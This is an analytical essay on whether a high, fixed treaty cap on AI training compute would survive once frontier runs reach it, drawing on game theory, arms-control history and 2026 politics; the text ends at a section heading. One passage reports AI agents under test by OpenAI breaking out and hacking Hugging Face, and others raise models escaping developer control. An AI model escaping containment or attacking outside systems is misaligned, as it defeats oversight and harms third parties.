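# Whether a high, fixed cap on AI training compute would hold once frontier training reaches it

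## What a high compute cap is, and what changes when training reaches it

A compute cap is a limit on how much computation anyone may use to train an artificial intelligence (AI) model. Governments would agree on the limit by treaty, and training above it would be illegal. Researchers and campaigners have proposed several such caps since 2023, mostly out of fear that developers will otherwise build systems that nobody can control. Some proposals set the cap near or below the amount of compute already used to train the largest models, while others set it higher than any model had used at the time.

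No international cap is in force. One of the most detailed proposals is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, who concede that the political will for it does not yet exist.

A high cap is easier to agree to than a low one because it restricts nobody when it is signed. It starts to restrict developers when the frontier, meaning the most capable models of the day and the training runs that produce them, reaches it. Governments then have to decide whether to uphold it. No such cap has been in force yet, so the evidence about that decision comes from theory, older treaties and the limits that AI developers have set for themselves.

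### Counting training compute

A modern AI model is essentially a very long list of numbers, and training changes those numbers a little at a time until the model does its task well. Training compute is the total amount of arithmetic this takes. It is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single calculation, such as an addition or multiplication, on numbers with a decimal point. FLOP/s measures speed, the number of these operations a chip performs each second. Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, compare the compute that a training run uses to the distance a car has travelled. A cap limits total compute, so a developer with slow chips can also reach it, but will take longer.

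The totals are so large that people write them as powers of ten. 10^24 is a 1 followed by 24 zeros, and each step up in the exponent multiplies the amount by ten, so a cap of 10^27 FLOP allows a thousand times as much training as a cap of 10^24. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* estimates that a 10^24 FLOP run costs around a million dollars and would take 730 days on 16 H100s, a common Nvidia AI chip. At the same rate, a 10^27 FLOP run would take almost four months on 100,000 of these chips.

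The institute, a nonprofit that wants to halt work on superintelligence until it is safe, chose to set its limit in FLOP, the amount of arithmetic used in training. It explains that developers can estimate this before they start, but learn what a model can do only after they have trained it. Governments would presumably rather limit capabilities directly, and FLOP is a rough measure of them, partly because better methods keep lowering the compute that a given capability requires.

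A cap also needs rules about what to count. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) proposes a cap and includes such rules in its appendices. Fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model, adds to that model's total. The total for a distilled model, which learns from the output of a larger one, includes the larger model's compute as well as its own. Trial models that the developer discards do not count. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) counts differently, defining a FLOP as an operation on 32-bit numbers, one of several formats that chips can use. The same figure in two treaties may therefore represent different amounts of computation.

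### Caps that forbid and thresholds that trigger duties

The best-known compute thresholds in law trigger extra duties but don't prohibit training. President Biden's executive order on AI, of October 2023, set a threshold of 10^26 operations, above which developers had reporting duties; President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 also uses a compute threshold to identify models whose developers have more duties to regulators. Pistillo and colleagues favour using compute this way, as a filter to help regulators decide where to look more closely. A developer who crosses such a threshold has to file a report or run some tests but can keep training, whereas a developer who reaches a cap has to stop.

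*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) surveys eight proposals for international control of AI. It calls a compute threshold strict if training above it is prohibited, and regulated if training above it requires a licence or monitoring. Only four of the proposals specify a number. Aguirre's essay and *A Narrow Path* (Miotti and colleagues, 2025) both set a strict threshold of 10^27 FLOP. Scher and colleagues chose 10^24 FLOP, and *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) uses 10^25 FLOP.

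The texts by Aguirre and by Scher and colleagues confirm the survey's figures. The entry at 10^25 is less certain. Al Ramiah and colleagues give 10^25 FLOP as an example of an initial ceiling above which a run gets closer scrutiny, which fits a regulated threshold better than a strict one. But their broader aim is a "pause button" that halts training above some critical amount, and Koopmanschap is an author of both papers, so they may well have intended the stricter reading.

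Miotti and Wasil (2023) had earlier recommended a global cap of 10^24 FLOP in *Taking control*, which they described as around the size of ChatGPT. A month later, Miotti wrote the same cap into a draft treaty.

| Proposal | Date | Training forbidden above (FLOP) | Oversight begins at (FLOP) | Position when proposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti and Wasil | October 2023 | 10^24 | a lower threshold, no figure | near or below the frontier |
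| Miotti, draft treaty | November 2023 | 10^24 | 10^21 | near or below the frontier |
| Aguirre | March 2025 | 10^27 | 10^25 | above the frontier |
| *A Narrow Path* | April 2025 | 10^27 | 10^25 | above the frontier |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | September 2025 | 10^25 (perhaps only a trigger) | none given | below the frontier |
| Scher and colleagues | November 2025 | 10^24 | 10^22 | below the frontier |

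The low numbers are deliberate. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Scher and his co-authors work, argues that nobody knows how much compute a dangerous system would take, so it is sensible to stop well short. Its cap is a little under the compute used to train two near-frontier models that anyone can download, DeepSeek-R1 (about 4 × 10^24 FLOP) and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B (about 5 × 10^24 FLOP). People could keep using existing models, but a new training run at the frontier would be illegal from the first day, so such an agreement would face its hardest political test before anyone signs it.

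A cap of 10^27 would be tested later. Aguirre notes that his figure was larger than the compute of any AI system trained by March 2025, and calls it a starting point, "adjustable as appropriate". Most of the other drafters also leave room to change the number, so a permanently fixed cap is stricter than what most of them have proposed. Even people who want a cap have evidently not settled how high it should be. Miotti is an author of three of the six texts, and the number in those three rose a thousandfold between 2023 and 2025.

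### Where the frontier stands

In September 2024, Belfield could still describe 10^26 FLOP as more than any training run had used (*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, 2024). A year later, the largest public estimate for a single model was about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, half the proposed cap of 10^27. The compute used to train frontier models had been growing about fivefold a year, which means it doubled roughly every five months, so some developer may already have passed the cap.

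It is not publicly known whether any training run has exceeded 10^27 FLOP. The companies behind the leading closed models keep the weights and training details private, including the compute used, and there is no public estimate for the closed models of 2026. Outsiders can still follow the hardware. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, a collection of data on the resources that go into AI, the record for computing capacity in a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. This growth makes a run above 10^27 FLOP feasible for more companies each year. It does not prove that anyone has carried one out, because companies also use the same chips to answer users' questions and run experiments, and can split them among these uses as they like.

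A government that wanted to sign a high cap today would therefore have trouble knowing whether 10^27 still was one.

### Slack and binding

A cap is slack while nobody wants to exceed it, and binding once someone would exceed it if the rules allowed. Suppose three developers are subject to a cap of 10^27 FLOP, and the largest runs they plan are 2, 3 and 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The cap doesn't change their plans, so it is slack. A year later, one of them wants to do a run of 2 × 10^27 FLOP and has the chips and money for it. The cap would cut that run in half, so it now binds, even though the other two still plan runs below it.

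A cap constrains developers if they want to train with more compute than it allows, whether or not any run has reached it. A developer who orders chips and electricity years ahead runs into the cap at the planning stage, long before any training run comes near it. Even after a run has reached the cap, it may not constrain anyone if larger runs are no longer worth their cost.

The headroom is the gap between the largest current training run and the cap. If the compute used in the largest run grows fivefold a year, training will reach a cap ten times as high as today's largest run in about 17 months, and a cap a hundred times as high in less than three years. Compliance during that period is weak evidence that governments will comply afterwards, since a cap that training hasn't reached requires little of them beyond accepting inspections.

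### Four things that can happen

Once the cap binds, a government that is party to it can do one of four things. The two lawful ways out are easy to see. In an *upward revision*, the parties raise the cap through the agreement's own procedure, and the new number appears in an official text. In a *withdrawal* ("denunciation" or "renunciation" in older treaties), a government gives notice, waits out the period the treaty requires, and is then free to train above the cap. A withdrawal leaves a dated document, usually with a stated reason.

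*Quiet noncompliance* is harder to establish. Here a government, or a developer it shields, exceeds the cap while claiming to respect it. The declared runs all look lawful, so an observer has to find other evidence, such as chips missing from the register, an undeclared data centre, or a model too capable for its stated compute. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites can reliably find sites of around 10,000 H100s or more, which draw about 10 megawatts, if the owner doesn't try to hide them. With deliberate concealment, they think, nobody could rule out hidden sites of between 10,000 and 100,000 chips.

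Given the institute's figure for chip speed, that range is fairly reassuring for a high cap. A secret site with 10,000 H100s would need more than three years to pass 10^27 FLOP. One with 100,000 could do it in about four months, but Koopmanschap and Barten consider a site of that size difficult to conceal. A cap of 10^24 FLOP gives much less protection against secret sites, since a thousand chips could break it in under two weeks. The difficulty of hiding a large site doesn't help against a false declaration at a known site, where inspectors would need access to the chips or to records of what ran on them. Faster chips will also let a cheat break the cap from a smaller building.

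The last possibility is *compliance*, in which developers give up larger runs they want because of the cap. It is easy to confuse with a cap that is still slack, because in both cases every declared run stays under the limit. If the largest runs cluster just below the cap while the same companies keep buying chips and their executives press governments for a higher limit, the cap is holding against real demand. If runs and chip orders both level off, developers have more likely lost interest in larger runs, and the cap has not been tested.

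These outcomes can also occur together. One government may comply while another cheats. A government may also get the cap raised by threatening to withdraw, and the record will then show only an orderly amendment. To judge whether the cap held, an observer has to find out who asked for the change and what they said they would do if it was refused.

Some people expect governments to raise or abandon the cap soon after it binds, because they accepted it only while it didn't require them to give anything up. Others think a cap can survive, because a government that keeps it gives up larger training runs but also prevents its rivals from doing them. A third group would replace the fixed number with a limit designed to move, so that governments never face a single moment when they must choose between keeping the agreement and advancing the frontier.

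## The case that the cap will be raised or abandoned

People who expect governments to raise or abandon a high cap once frontier training reaches it draw on political science and economics from well before the current AI industry. Some of their arguments could hold even if others turned out to be wrong.

### Why easy compliance proves little

In the early 1990s, several political scientists and legal scholars reported that states mostly obey the treaties they sign, even though hardly anyone punishes those that don't. They concluded that enforcement matters little. They thought states usually break rules because of vague wording, weak administration or economic changes outside their control, and that the remedy is to help them comply. On this view, a compute cap with good inspectors and a competent secretariat might hold without any threat of punishment.

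Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accepted the finding but not the conclusion. States choose which treaties to sign, and they mostly choose undemanding ones. The article compares the scholars who drew the conclusion to a school board member who counts wrong notes at concerts in two districts. The orchestras in her district have lost three quarters of their rehearsals but make no more mistakes than the others. She decides that rehearsals are useless, without considering that her orchestras may have switched to easier pieces.

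To allow for how hard a treaty is to comply with, Downs and his co-authors look at its "depth of cooperation", which is how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. Several famous arms treaties were shallow by this measure. The SALT I agreement of 1972 froze the number of American and Soviet land-based missile launchers when the United States was building none, and it let the Soviet Union finish the ones it had started. SALT II allowed the total number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 percent.

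A cap set above the largest training run developers want doesn't restrict them, so years of compliance with it are little evidence that it will hold once it does. From then on, the cap becomes more restrictive every year without anyone amending it, as developers want larger runs. If it limits developers to half the compute they want for their largest run, then a year later, at the fivefold annual growth of recent years, it will limit them to a tenth.

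Deeper agreements need stronger enforcement. Downs and colleagues illustrate this with a model of two countries that start with tariffs of 100 percent and agree to cut them. As the cuts get larger, the gain from cheating grows faster than the gain from the treaty. A cut of 5 percent holds if each country would answer a violation by abandoning the treaty for two periods. Even a punishment that never ends can support a cut of no more than 37.19 percent. These figures depend on the model's assumed payoffs and don't apply to AI, but the pattern is worrying for a fixed cap because its parties would have to keep strengthening their threats just to maintain it.

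Two arms control treaties are counterexamples. The treaty on intermediate-range nuclear forces eliminated a whole class of missiles, and the START treaty cut the warheads it covered by about 40 percent. Neither provided for enforcement. Downs and colleagues reply that these treaties look deep only when compared with the plans of a Soviet political system that no longer exists. This reply works better for START, signed in 1991 as that system fell apart, than for the missile treaty, signed in 1987.

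Costly rules can also hold when someone enforces them. From 1954 to 1978, an international regime limited the oil that tankers could discharge at sea, but discharges ran at three to thirty times the legal limit or more. Regulators then required tankers to have separate ballast tanks. Port authorities could detain a ship without the right certificate, which would cost its operator about $20,000 a day. Almost all tankers complied, even though the tanks were expensive and took up cargo space.

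So the argument from selection removes one reason for confidence in a cap, the years of compliance with it, but doesn't show that the cap will fail. To show that, pessimists need to explain what governments will want once the cap starts to limit training.

### When a promise has done its work

One such account comes from economics. In *Rules Rather than Discretion*, Kydland and Prescott (1977) showed that a plan can be the best available when a government announces it but no longer the best when the time comes to carry it out. Economists call this time inconsistency. It can happen without a change of government or any surprise, and Kydland and Prescott say explicitly that short-sightedness isn't the cause.

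The simplest example in Kydland and Prescott's "Rules Rather than Discretion" is a flood plain where it would be better if nobody built houses. A government can announce that it will never pay for dams there, and if people believed it, they would stay away and the government would save its money. But once the houses exist, building the dams is better than letting the houses flood. People foresee this, so they build, and the government pays for the dams.

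In the mathematical version, people's decisions in the first period depend partly on the policy they expect in the second. A government that could bind itself would take this influence into account when choosing the later policy. But a government that is free to choose again in the second period ignores it, because people have already made their decisions. It generally picks a different policy, and the result is worse for everyone by the government's own standards.

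A promise to keep the cap has much of its effect before training reaches the cap. A developer who believes the promise orders fewer chips, and a rival government that believes it feels less need to hurry. Once training reaches the cap, those decisions have already been made, and the remaining choice is whether to have a more capable model. If developers expect the government to give way at that point, they will build the data centres anyway. The idle chips then become a reason to raise the cap, much as houses built on a flood plain become a reason to build dams.

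The problem can sometimes be solved. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott's Contribution to Dynamic Macroeconomics* (2004), written when the two won the Nobel prize in economics, this research inspired the central bank reforms that many countries undertook from the early 1990s. The academy thinks these reforms arguably helped keep inflation low and stable. Kydland and Prescott themselves give another encouraging example, patents. Once an invention exists, society would gain by letting everyone copy it, yet few people seriously propose cancelling patents whenever a useful invention appears.

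Those remedies work inside a single country, where a legislature can hand a decision to an independent body and courts can protect a right. A treaty has no such authority above it. But the flood plain analogy is imperfect in a way that favours the cap. People decide once to stay off the flood plain, whereas a rival has to keep restraining itself every year, so a government that abandons the cap stands to lose its rival's future restraint.

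### When one government is tempted to cheat

How much that prospect is worth depends on how a government values the future, and a standard game makes the trade-off precise. Suppose two governments have agreed to a cap, and in each round, say a year, each decides whether to keep to it. Four payoffs describe a round:

- R, the reward, is what each government gets if both keep to the cap.
- T, the temptation, is what a government gets if it trains above the cap while the other keeps to it.
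- P, the punishment, is what each gets if both train above the cap.
- S, often called the sucker's payoff, is what a government gets if it keeps to the cap while the other trains above it.

If each government ranks the outcomes, from best to worst, as cheating alone, both complying, both cheating, and complying alone, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Each government does better by cheating, whatever the other does, but both are worse off if both cheat than if both comply.

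In a single round, both would cheat. Repetition can change this, because each can threaten to respond. The harshest response is the "grim strategy", which *Reputation and Repeated Games* sets out in two steps: start by cooperating, and continue until any player defects, then defect forever. Let δ (delta), a number between 0 and 1, be the weight on the future, meaning how much a payoff in the next round counts compared with the same payoff now. A government that always keeps to the cap gets

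R + δR + δ²R + … = R/(1 − δ).

One that cheats gets T once and P in every round after that:

T + δP + δ²P + … = T + δP/(1 − δ).

Keeping to the cap is at least as good if

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

Suppose that, in arbitrary units, a government receives R = 10 per round while all comply and P = 4 per round after cooperation breaks down. If the cap is slack, the payoff from cheating, T, is no higher than R, and even a government that cares nothing for the future will comply. If the cap barely binds and T is 11, a government that cheats gains 1 now and loses 6 in each later round. Cooperation then lasts if δ, the weight governments place on the next round relative to the current one, is at least 1/7, or about 0.14. If the cap binds hard and T reaches 16, δ must be at least 0.5. Governments patient enough to comply when the cap barely binds may not be patient enough when it binds hard, even though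 the treaty and their patience are unchanged.

Still, a weight of 0.5 is not hard to reach. An interest rate of 5 percent a year corresponds to a weight of about 0.95, the value Downs and colleagues use in their tariff model. If cheating took five years to discover, so that each round lasted five years, the weight would fall only to about 0.77. Ordinary impatience is therefore not enough to break the cap. A leader who cares only about their own time in office, and has an even chance of losing it before the next round, has a weight just under 0.5, but a government's decisions usually reflect more than one person's career.

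The pessimist does better to question P. In the game, a party that cheats gains for one round and then returns to an equal race, but in AI its head start might last. *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* (Goldstein 2026), an article for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, quotes a warning from the AI developer Anthropic that "whoever continues while others pause could inherit the lead". The table shows how such a lead affects the violator's calculation.

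| Situation | R | T | Violator's payoff in later rounds | Weight on the future needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cap barely binds | 10 | 11 | 4 | 0.14 |
| Cap binds hard | 10 | 16 | 4 | 0.50 |
| Cap binds hard, and the violator keeps part of its lead | 10 | 16 | 8 | 0.75 |
| Cap binds hard, and the violator's lead makes up for the lost treaty | 10 | 16 | 10 | 1.00 |

In the last row, no threat of a renewed race can deter a government that discounts the future at all. Deterrence also fails if both governments expect the contest to end, for instance because one country's AI becomes so capable that the other can't catch up. Nobody can punish cheating in the final round, so both will cheat then. Because both know this, they will also cheat in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

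Nobody has good evidence on whether a lead from one illicit training run would last that long. If other governments caught the violator within months, it would have one better model and a rival with strong reason to catch up. But Anthropic's warning also covers violations that go undetected, since training runs are easier to conceal than missile silos.

### When everyone wants a higher number

In the cases so far, one government gains at the other's expense. The cap is also in danger if both come to want more compute. Suppose that keeping the old cap is still worth 10 to each government in each round, but both now value a higher agreed cap at 12. Each then gains 2 per round if they amend the treaty, and neither has to cheat.

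The threats that deter cheating wouldn't stop the governments from agreeing to raise the cap, because each would have to punish a change it wants itself. Greater patience doesn't help either, because a higher δ makes cheating less attractive but also makes a permanent gain of 2 a year more valuable. Two farsighted governments with excellent inspectors and complete trust in each other would raise this cap sooner than two suspicious ones, who might spend years arguing over the details. The US Congress, which answers to no treaty partner, has likewise raised the federal debt limit many times.

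Game theorists call an agreement that avoids this weakness *renegotiation-proof*, meaning that the parties never reach a point where all of them would prefer to abandon what it prescribes for something else. Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, developed the idea because they doubted threats like the grim strategy, in which both players defect forever after one cheats. Endless defection hurts the innocent player too, and since the two can talk, both would gain by agreeing to start again. If both know in advance that they will do so, the threat does not deter either of them from cheating.

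Farrell and Maskin distinguish a weak and a strong version of the test. An agreement passes the weak version if it never prescribes a course of action, even as a punishment, that is worse for both players than another course it prescribes. It passes the strong version if, in addition, there is no point at which both players would prefer another agreement that passes the weak version.

Cooperation in a two-player prisoner's dilemma can still survive if the players are patient and the punishment benefits the injured party. After a violation, the violator keeps to the cap for one round while the other government trains above it. With the numbers for a hard-binding cap and S set at 1, the violator gets 1 in that round and the injured party gets 16 instead of its usual 10, so the injured party has no incentive to waive the punishment. One such round deters cheating if the weight on the future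 is at least 0.67, compared with 0.5 under the grim strategy. Günther, Kuzmics and Salomon (2019), in *A note on "Renegotiation in repeated games"*, later found a mistake in Farrell and Maskin's general proof and repaired it with slightly stricter conditions.

For AI, this punishment requires the innocent party to train above the cap, which is what the cap exists to prevent. If governments signed because they thought such models were dangerous to everyone, the innocent party might not want to train one. The violator might not accept the arrangement either, if it believes that one unanswered training run could settle the race.

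More parties make matters worse. Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, applied the test to treaties among many countries, with problems such as climate change in mind. He calls an agreement "collectively rational" if there is no feasible alternative that every party prefers. In his model, a country that cooperates gets −c + dz and one that defects gets bz, where z is the number of countries that cooperate and b, c and d are constants. Full cooperation among N countries can withstand renegotiation only if

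N ≤ (b + c)/d.

In the model, with b = 2, c = 10 and d = 3, seven countries would all gain from full cooperation, but no more than four can sustain it. When one country in a large group cheats, the others would lose so much by suspending cooperation that they would rather overlook the cheating. The model implies that all the world's countries can sustain full cooperation only when there is little to gain from it.

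A cap on frontier training may escape the worst of this, since for now the countries that matter most are the United States and China, and agreements are easiest with two parties. But Barrett also points out that, however many countries are involved, international law has a strong norm that states should keep the agreements they are party to, but none that requires them to be parties. Even a government that would never cheat can ask for an amendment or lawfully leave, as Japan did when it renounced the naval treaties in 1934.

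The leading country may be able to get the cap raised over the other's objection by threatening to leave the treaty. The country that is behind benefits from a limit that stops the leader, and if changes require unanimity, it can veto a higher cap, but the veto protects the cap only if the leader will accept it. Suppose the old cap is worth 10 to the country that is behind, a higher cap is worth 7, and the collapse of the treaty is worth 4. If the leader can credibly threaten to withdraw, the other country will accept the higher cap, because 7 is better than 4.

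Farrell and Maskin's players also face the same payoffs in every round, whereas the value of a larger training run changes as AI develops. A treaty cannot guarantee that its parties will keep preferring the cap they agreed to. The argument from joint revision therefore depends on a forecast that, when training reaches the cap, governments will see more benefit than danger in exceeding it.

### Who expects limits to fail

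Some influential people already talk as if that forecast were settled. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, he expects great benefits from it, and he believes developers can build it safely. Yet in the same essay he asks for laws to pace the frontier, with speed limits to prevent AI systems from fully taking over the work of improving themselves. So he objects more to stopping than to limits as such. A permanent cap is close to what he rejects, because it would eventually stop the growth of training compute, though not necessarily progress in AI.

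Goldstein is more sympathetic to a pause but doubts that it can happen. He lists the obstacles Anthropic named in a June 2026 report. Several well-resourced laboratories in more than one country would have to stop under the same conditions, and each would have to verify that the others had stopped. Earlier arms control regimes took decades to build, and Anthropic doesn't think AI will allow that much time. Goldstein adds that the greatest obstacle may be China, which Anthropic's report left out. In his view, Beijing is determined to close the American lead in computing capacity, and its interest in safeguards is largely a way to blunt that lead.

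This argument is about whether the two countries will ever agree to a pause. Governments that had signed a high cap would already have overcome some of these obstacles, including building an inspection system. But they would still be rivals, and the rivalry would matter most when the cap began to limit training. Either country might then want more compute than the cap allowed, China to pass the United States if it was catching up, or the United States to recover if it was falling behind.

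President Trump has also spoken against slowing down, vowing in September 2026 never to "stifle" AI, according to the Associated Press. His government has signed no cap, so the statement is direct evidence only about whether it would join one, and indirect evidence about whether it would keep one. But it suggests how an American president might describe a binding cap to voters. Around the same time, the White House agreed to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, a step that Amodei applauds and that doesn't require anyone to train less.

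Commercial pressure would also push governments to raise or abandon the cap. Amodei, whose company sells access to its models, concedes that competition can drive developers to lower their standards, although he thinks the wish to attract staff and customers can also raise them. Several developers have already relaxed their self-imposed safety pledges. Downs and colleagues describe how similar pressure affects trade agreements. Leaders know that protecting an industry will sometimes gain them more support from the industry than it loses them among voters, but they can't predict when. They therefore agree on penalties high enough to prevent constant cheating but low enough that they can still cheat at those times. Pressure from AI companies could likewise lead governments to set penalties low enough to allow occasional breaches of a cap, long before any company wanted to exceed it.

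### If governments grow more afraid

In all of these arguments, the appeal of a larger model rises over time. But governments might instead become more afraid of models above the cap, for example if they come to believe that such a model could escape its developers' control. If a successful violation is then worth 8 to a government instead of 16, it gets less from cheating than the 10 it gets from keeping to the cap. It wouldn't vote for a higher cap either. A smaller shift also helps: if T falls to 12 and P to 0 because a race now looks disastrous, the weight governments must place on the future for cooperation to hold drops from 0.5 to about 0.17.

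Barrett's example of such payoffs is the ban on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. He argues that the benefit was so large compared with the cost that every industrial country would have wanted a ban even if no other country adopted one. Downs and colleagues cite the treaty behind the ban, the Montreal Protocol, as a case of shallow cooperation, since most of the cuts came before states had ratified it. The two readings are compatible, and together they are fairly encouraging for a cap, because an agreement can last without strong enforcement if its parties would mostly want to do what it says anyway. Downs and colleagues also concede that changes in technology, prices, domestic politics and ideas have done more for international cooperation than enforcement and dispute resolution combined.

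Developers show signs of growing fear. Anthropic withheld a model from release in April 2026 because it could find weaknesses in secure computer networks, and Amodei writes that the company would stop if it no longer believed that AI could be built safely. His view that a pause is undesirable therefore depends on a judgement about risk that he says he might revise.

But fear can also make a government want the larger model more. Goldstein reports that Anthropic engineers were working inside the US National Security Agency on offensive cyber operations, and that in June the Commerce Department ordered the company to cut off foreign nationals from its two newest models. A government that does these things takes the danger seriously and wants the dangerous models for itself. Alarming news gives a government a reason to keep the cap if it mainly fears losing control of its own AI, but makes the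 cap harder to keep if it mainly fears that a rival will build the larger model first, unless it trusts the inspectors to catch the rival in time.

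## The case that the cap can hold

Few people have defended a high, fixed cap. Those who think limits on AI can last mostly want a low limit or a complete pause. Some of their arguments also support a cap of 10^27 FLOP, as do older ideas about bargaining and treaties that were not developed with AI in mind.

### One refusal is enough

In a treaty between two powers, the cap stays in force until both governments agree to change it. If either one fears what a higher cap would allow, it can keep the cap where it is by refusing to sign an amendment, and it doesn't have to persuade the other.

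The country that is behind, currently China, has the clearest reason to refuse. The newsletter ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts Chinese developers about six to seven months behind American ones.

The leader could still overcome a refusal by threatening to leave the treaty. But leaving might gain it less than it hopes, because the country behind learns from the leader's work. ChinaTalk estimates that China would be 13 to 14 months behind, about twice as far as it is now, if it couldn't follow American developers so closely. If those developers trained larger models, Chinese developers could copy those too. This weakens the threat, but a lead of a few months could still matter a great deal.

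If a treaty set the cap, American law might also make it hard to raise. An amendment to a treaty normally needs the consent of two thirds of the Senate, so 34 senators could block a higher cap even if the president and China both wanted it. But the same requirement could prevent such a treaty in the first place. Jeremie Harris, a co-founder of the AI security firm Gladstone AI, told Shapira in *"AI Chernobyl" Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause* that a treaty with China is a "non-starter" because the Senate would have to ratify it. Harris expects a direct deal between the two presidents instead, which a later president could change without the Senate. Presidents have also withdrawn from full treaties without the Senate's consent.

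If both governments come to want more compute, as the previous section supposed, nobody remains to refuse.

### The pull of a round number

Thomas Schelling, an American economist, described a different source of stability in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). He asked people to call heads or tails and try to match a partner they couldn't talk to. Of 42 people, 36 chose heads. Heads is no better than tails, but people expected their partners to think of it first. Schelling called a choice that people expect each other to make a focal point.

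Schelling thought focal points also limit wars. In the Second World War, the armies fighting in Europe did not use poison gas against each other on the battlefield, and he noted how simple the rule of "no gas" was. A rule that allowed some gas would have raised questions about how much, where and against whom, and the enemies had no good way to settle them.

A cap of 10^27 FLOP could work in a similar way. If governments let developers use twice as much, they would find it hard to justify refusing three times as much. A government might therefore defend the cap even if it saw no special danger just above it, because it wouldn't trust its rival to stop at any other number.

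However, people count training compute in powers of ten, and 10^28 is as round a number as 10^27. The published proposals already use 10^24, 10^25 and 10^27. Two governments that wanted a higher cap would have an obvious number to agree on. Schelling's example also depends on a difference in kind between some gas and none, whereas a model trained with slightly more than 10^27 FLOP is much like one trained with slightly less. A ban on all new frontier training would be closer to his example.

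Still, Schelling's argument helps explain how a move to 10^28 would damage the agreement. Training would soon reach the new cap, and developers who had seen governments give way once would plan for 10^29. The focal point is therefore a reason to resist the first increase, but it offers much less protection against later ones.

### Whether fear will rise in time

Growing fear of larger models could give governments a reason to keep the cap when it begins to bind. Events in 2026 are some evidence that fear will grow by then.

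In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The writer Jasmine Sun argues on ChinaTalk's podcast *ModelTalk* that the public was already angry about data centres when the news broke, and that the two concerns merged. In September, Amodei called for the industry to slow down, and executives at OpenAI, SpaceX and Microsoft echoed him. Investors took the possibility of a slowdown seriously enough to sell. Nvidia's shares fell 3 percent on the following Monday and Intel's fell 6 percent, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Talk of AI pause slams Nvidia, AMD and Intel* (2026).

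The concern also showed in the November elections. Voters went against the industry in 40 of 41 ballot measures related to data centres, and the governor of Texas lost to an opponent who had campaigned for a moratorium on building them. In *The midterms weren't really about data centers*, Krueger (2026) interprets these results as a demand to pause AI itself. He cites polls in which Americans across the political spectrum favour a pause, and reports that 70 percent of Democrats would support American companies pausing alone until Congress acts.

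Krueger, an AI researcher who campaigns for a pause, infers more from the votes than they show, because someone can oppose a data centre over electricity bills and have no opinion about training. The polls are better evidence, but they measure support for a pause before anyone has had to give anything up for it. All of this evidence is also American, and a cap would need China's participation.

People who fear AI have not always slowed down, either. In *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, Rodriguez reports that two thirds of Americans think AI is moving too fast and that many of the people building it agree. She explains that each company keeps going because a rival would take its customers, investors and researchers if it stopped. OpenAI paused training after the July hack and then resumed it. Anthropic asked in June for a way to slow down collectively, but earlier in the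 year it had loosened its own promise to halt dangerous work. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic calls for AI pause button to let humans take stock* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. President Trump dismissed the September warnings and said the United States had to stay ahead of China.

Fear also helps the cap hold only if governments fear future training. The agents that hacked Hugging Face ran on models that already existed, so a cap on future training would not have stopped them. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) argues more generally that once developers have trained dangerous systems, limits on training matter less and regulators need to control how people run those systems. Frightened governments might therefore regulate use or set a much lower cap, and lose interest in the original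 one.

Meanwhile, companies' growing investment makes stopping more expensive. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) cites an estimate that Anthropic alone entered compute agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. An online essay, *We need a hardware moratorium now*, argues that within a few years such spending will make stopping politically impossible, however great the danger. This is a particular problem for a high cap, because companies can keep investing for years before it restricts them. A frightening event would help the cap most if it happened in the months before training reached the cap. Harris and his brother Edouard expect a disaster bad enough to push Trump and Xi Jinping into a deal, but nobody planning a treaty can know when such a disaster would happen.

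### Why states mostly keep their treaties

Downs and colleagues were responding to optimists about compliance, including the American international law scholars Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes. In *On Compliance* (1993), Chayes and Chayes gave three reasons why states usually intend to keep the treaties they sign. Governments negotiate the terms and can refuse those that don't suit them, officials find it easier to follow a settled rule than to reconsider it every time, and most officials accept that law creates an obligation. Chayes and Chayes blamed most violations on unclear treaty terms and states' limited capacity to comply, and thought deliberate cheating was too rare to design every treaty around.

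A compute cap does fairly well by these criteria. A numerical limit is clearer than most treaty language, provided the parties agree on how to count compute. The governments that matter most can afford inspectors and experts. Once a licensing office exists and developers have built its rules into their planning, complying becomes routine, and a developer that wants to exceed the cap has to involve many employees in breaking the law.

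The objection from Downs and colleagues, that most treaties require little of their parties, still applies while the cap is above what frontier training uses. Another difficulty is that Chayes and Chayes explain only why states don't break treaties, and a government can seek a higher cap without breaking one.

The 1972 treaty that restricted American and Soviet missile defences survived a serious violation but ended when one party lawfully withdrew. In 1983, the United States found that the Soviet Union was building a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, where the treaty didn't allow it. The Soviet government eventually admitted the violation and dismantled the radar, and the United States stayed in the treaty throughout. In 2002, the United States left, after giving the required notice, because it wanted defences that the treaty prohibited. A compute cap could also end through lawful withdrawal,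 even after decades of good compliance.

Chayes and Chayes expected treaties to adapt as conditions changed. Their theory gives good reason to doubt that governments will cheat on a cap, but much less reason to think that its level will stay the same.

### A pause built into the chips

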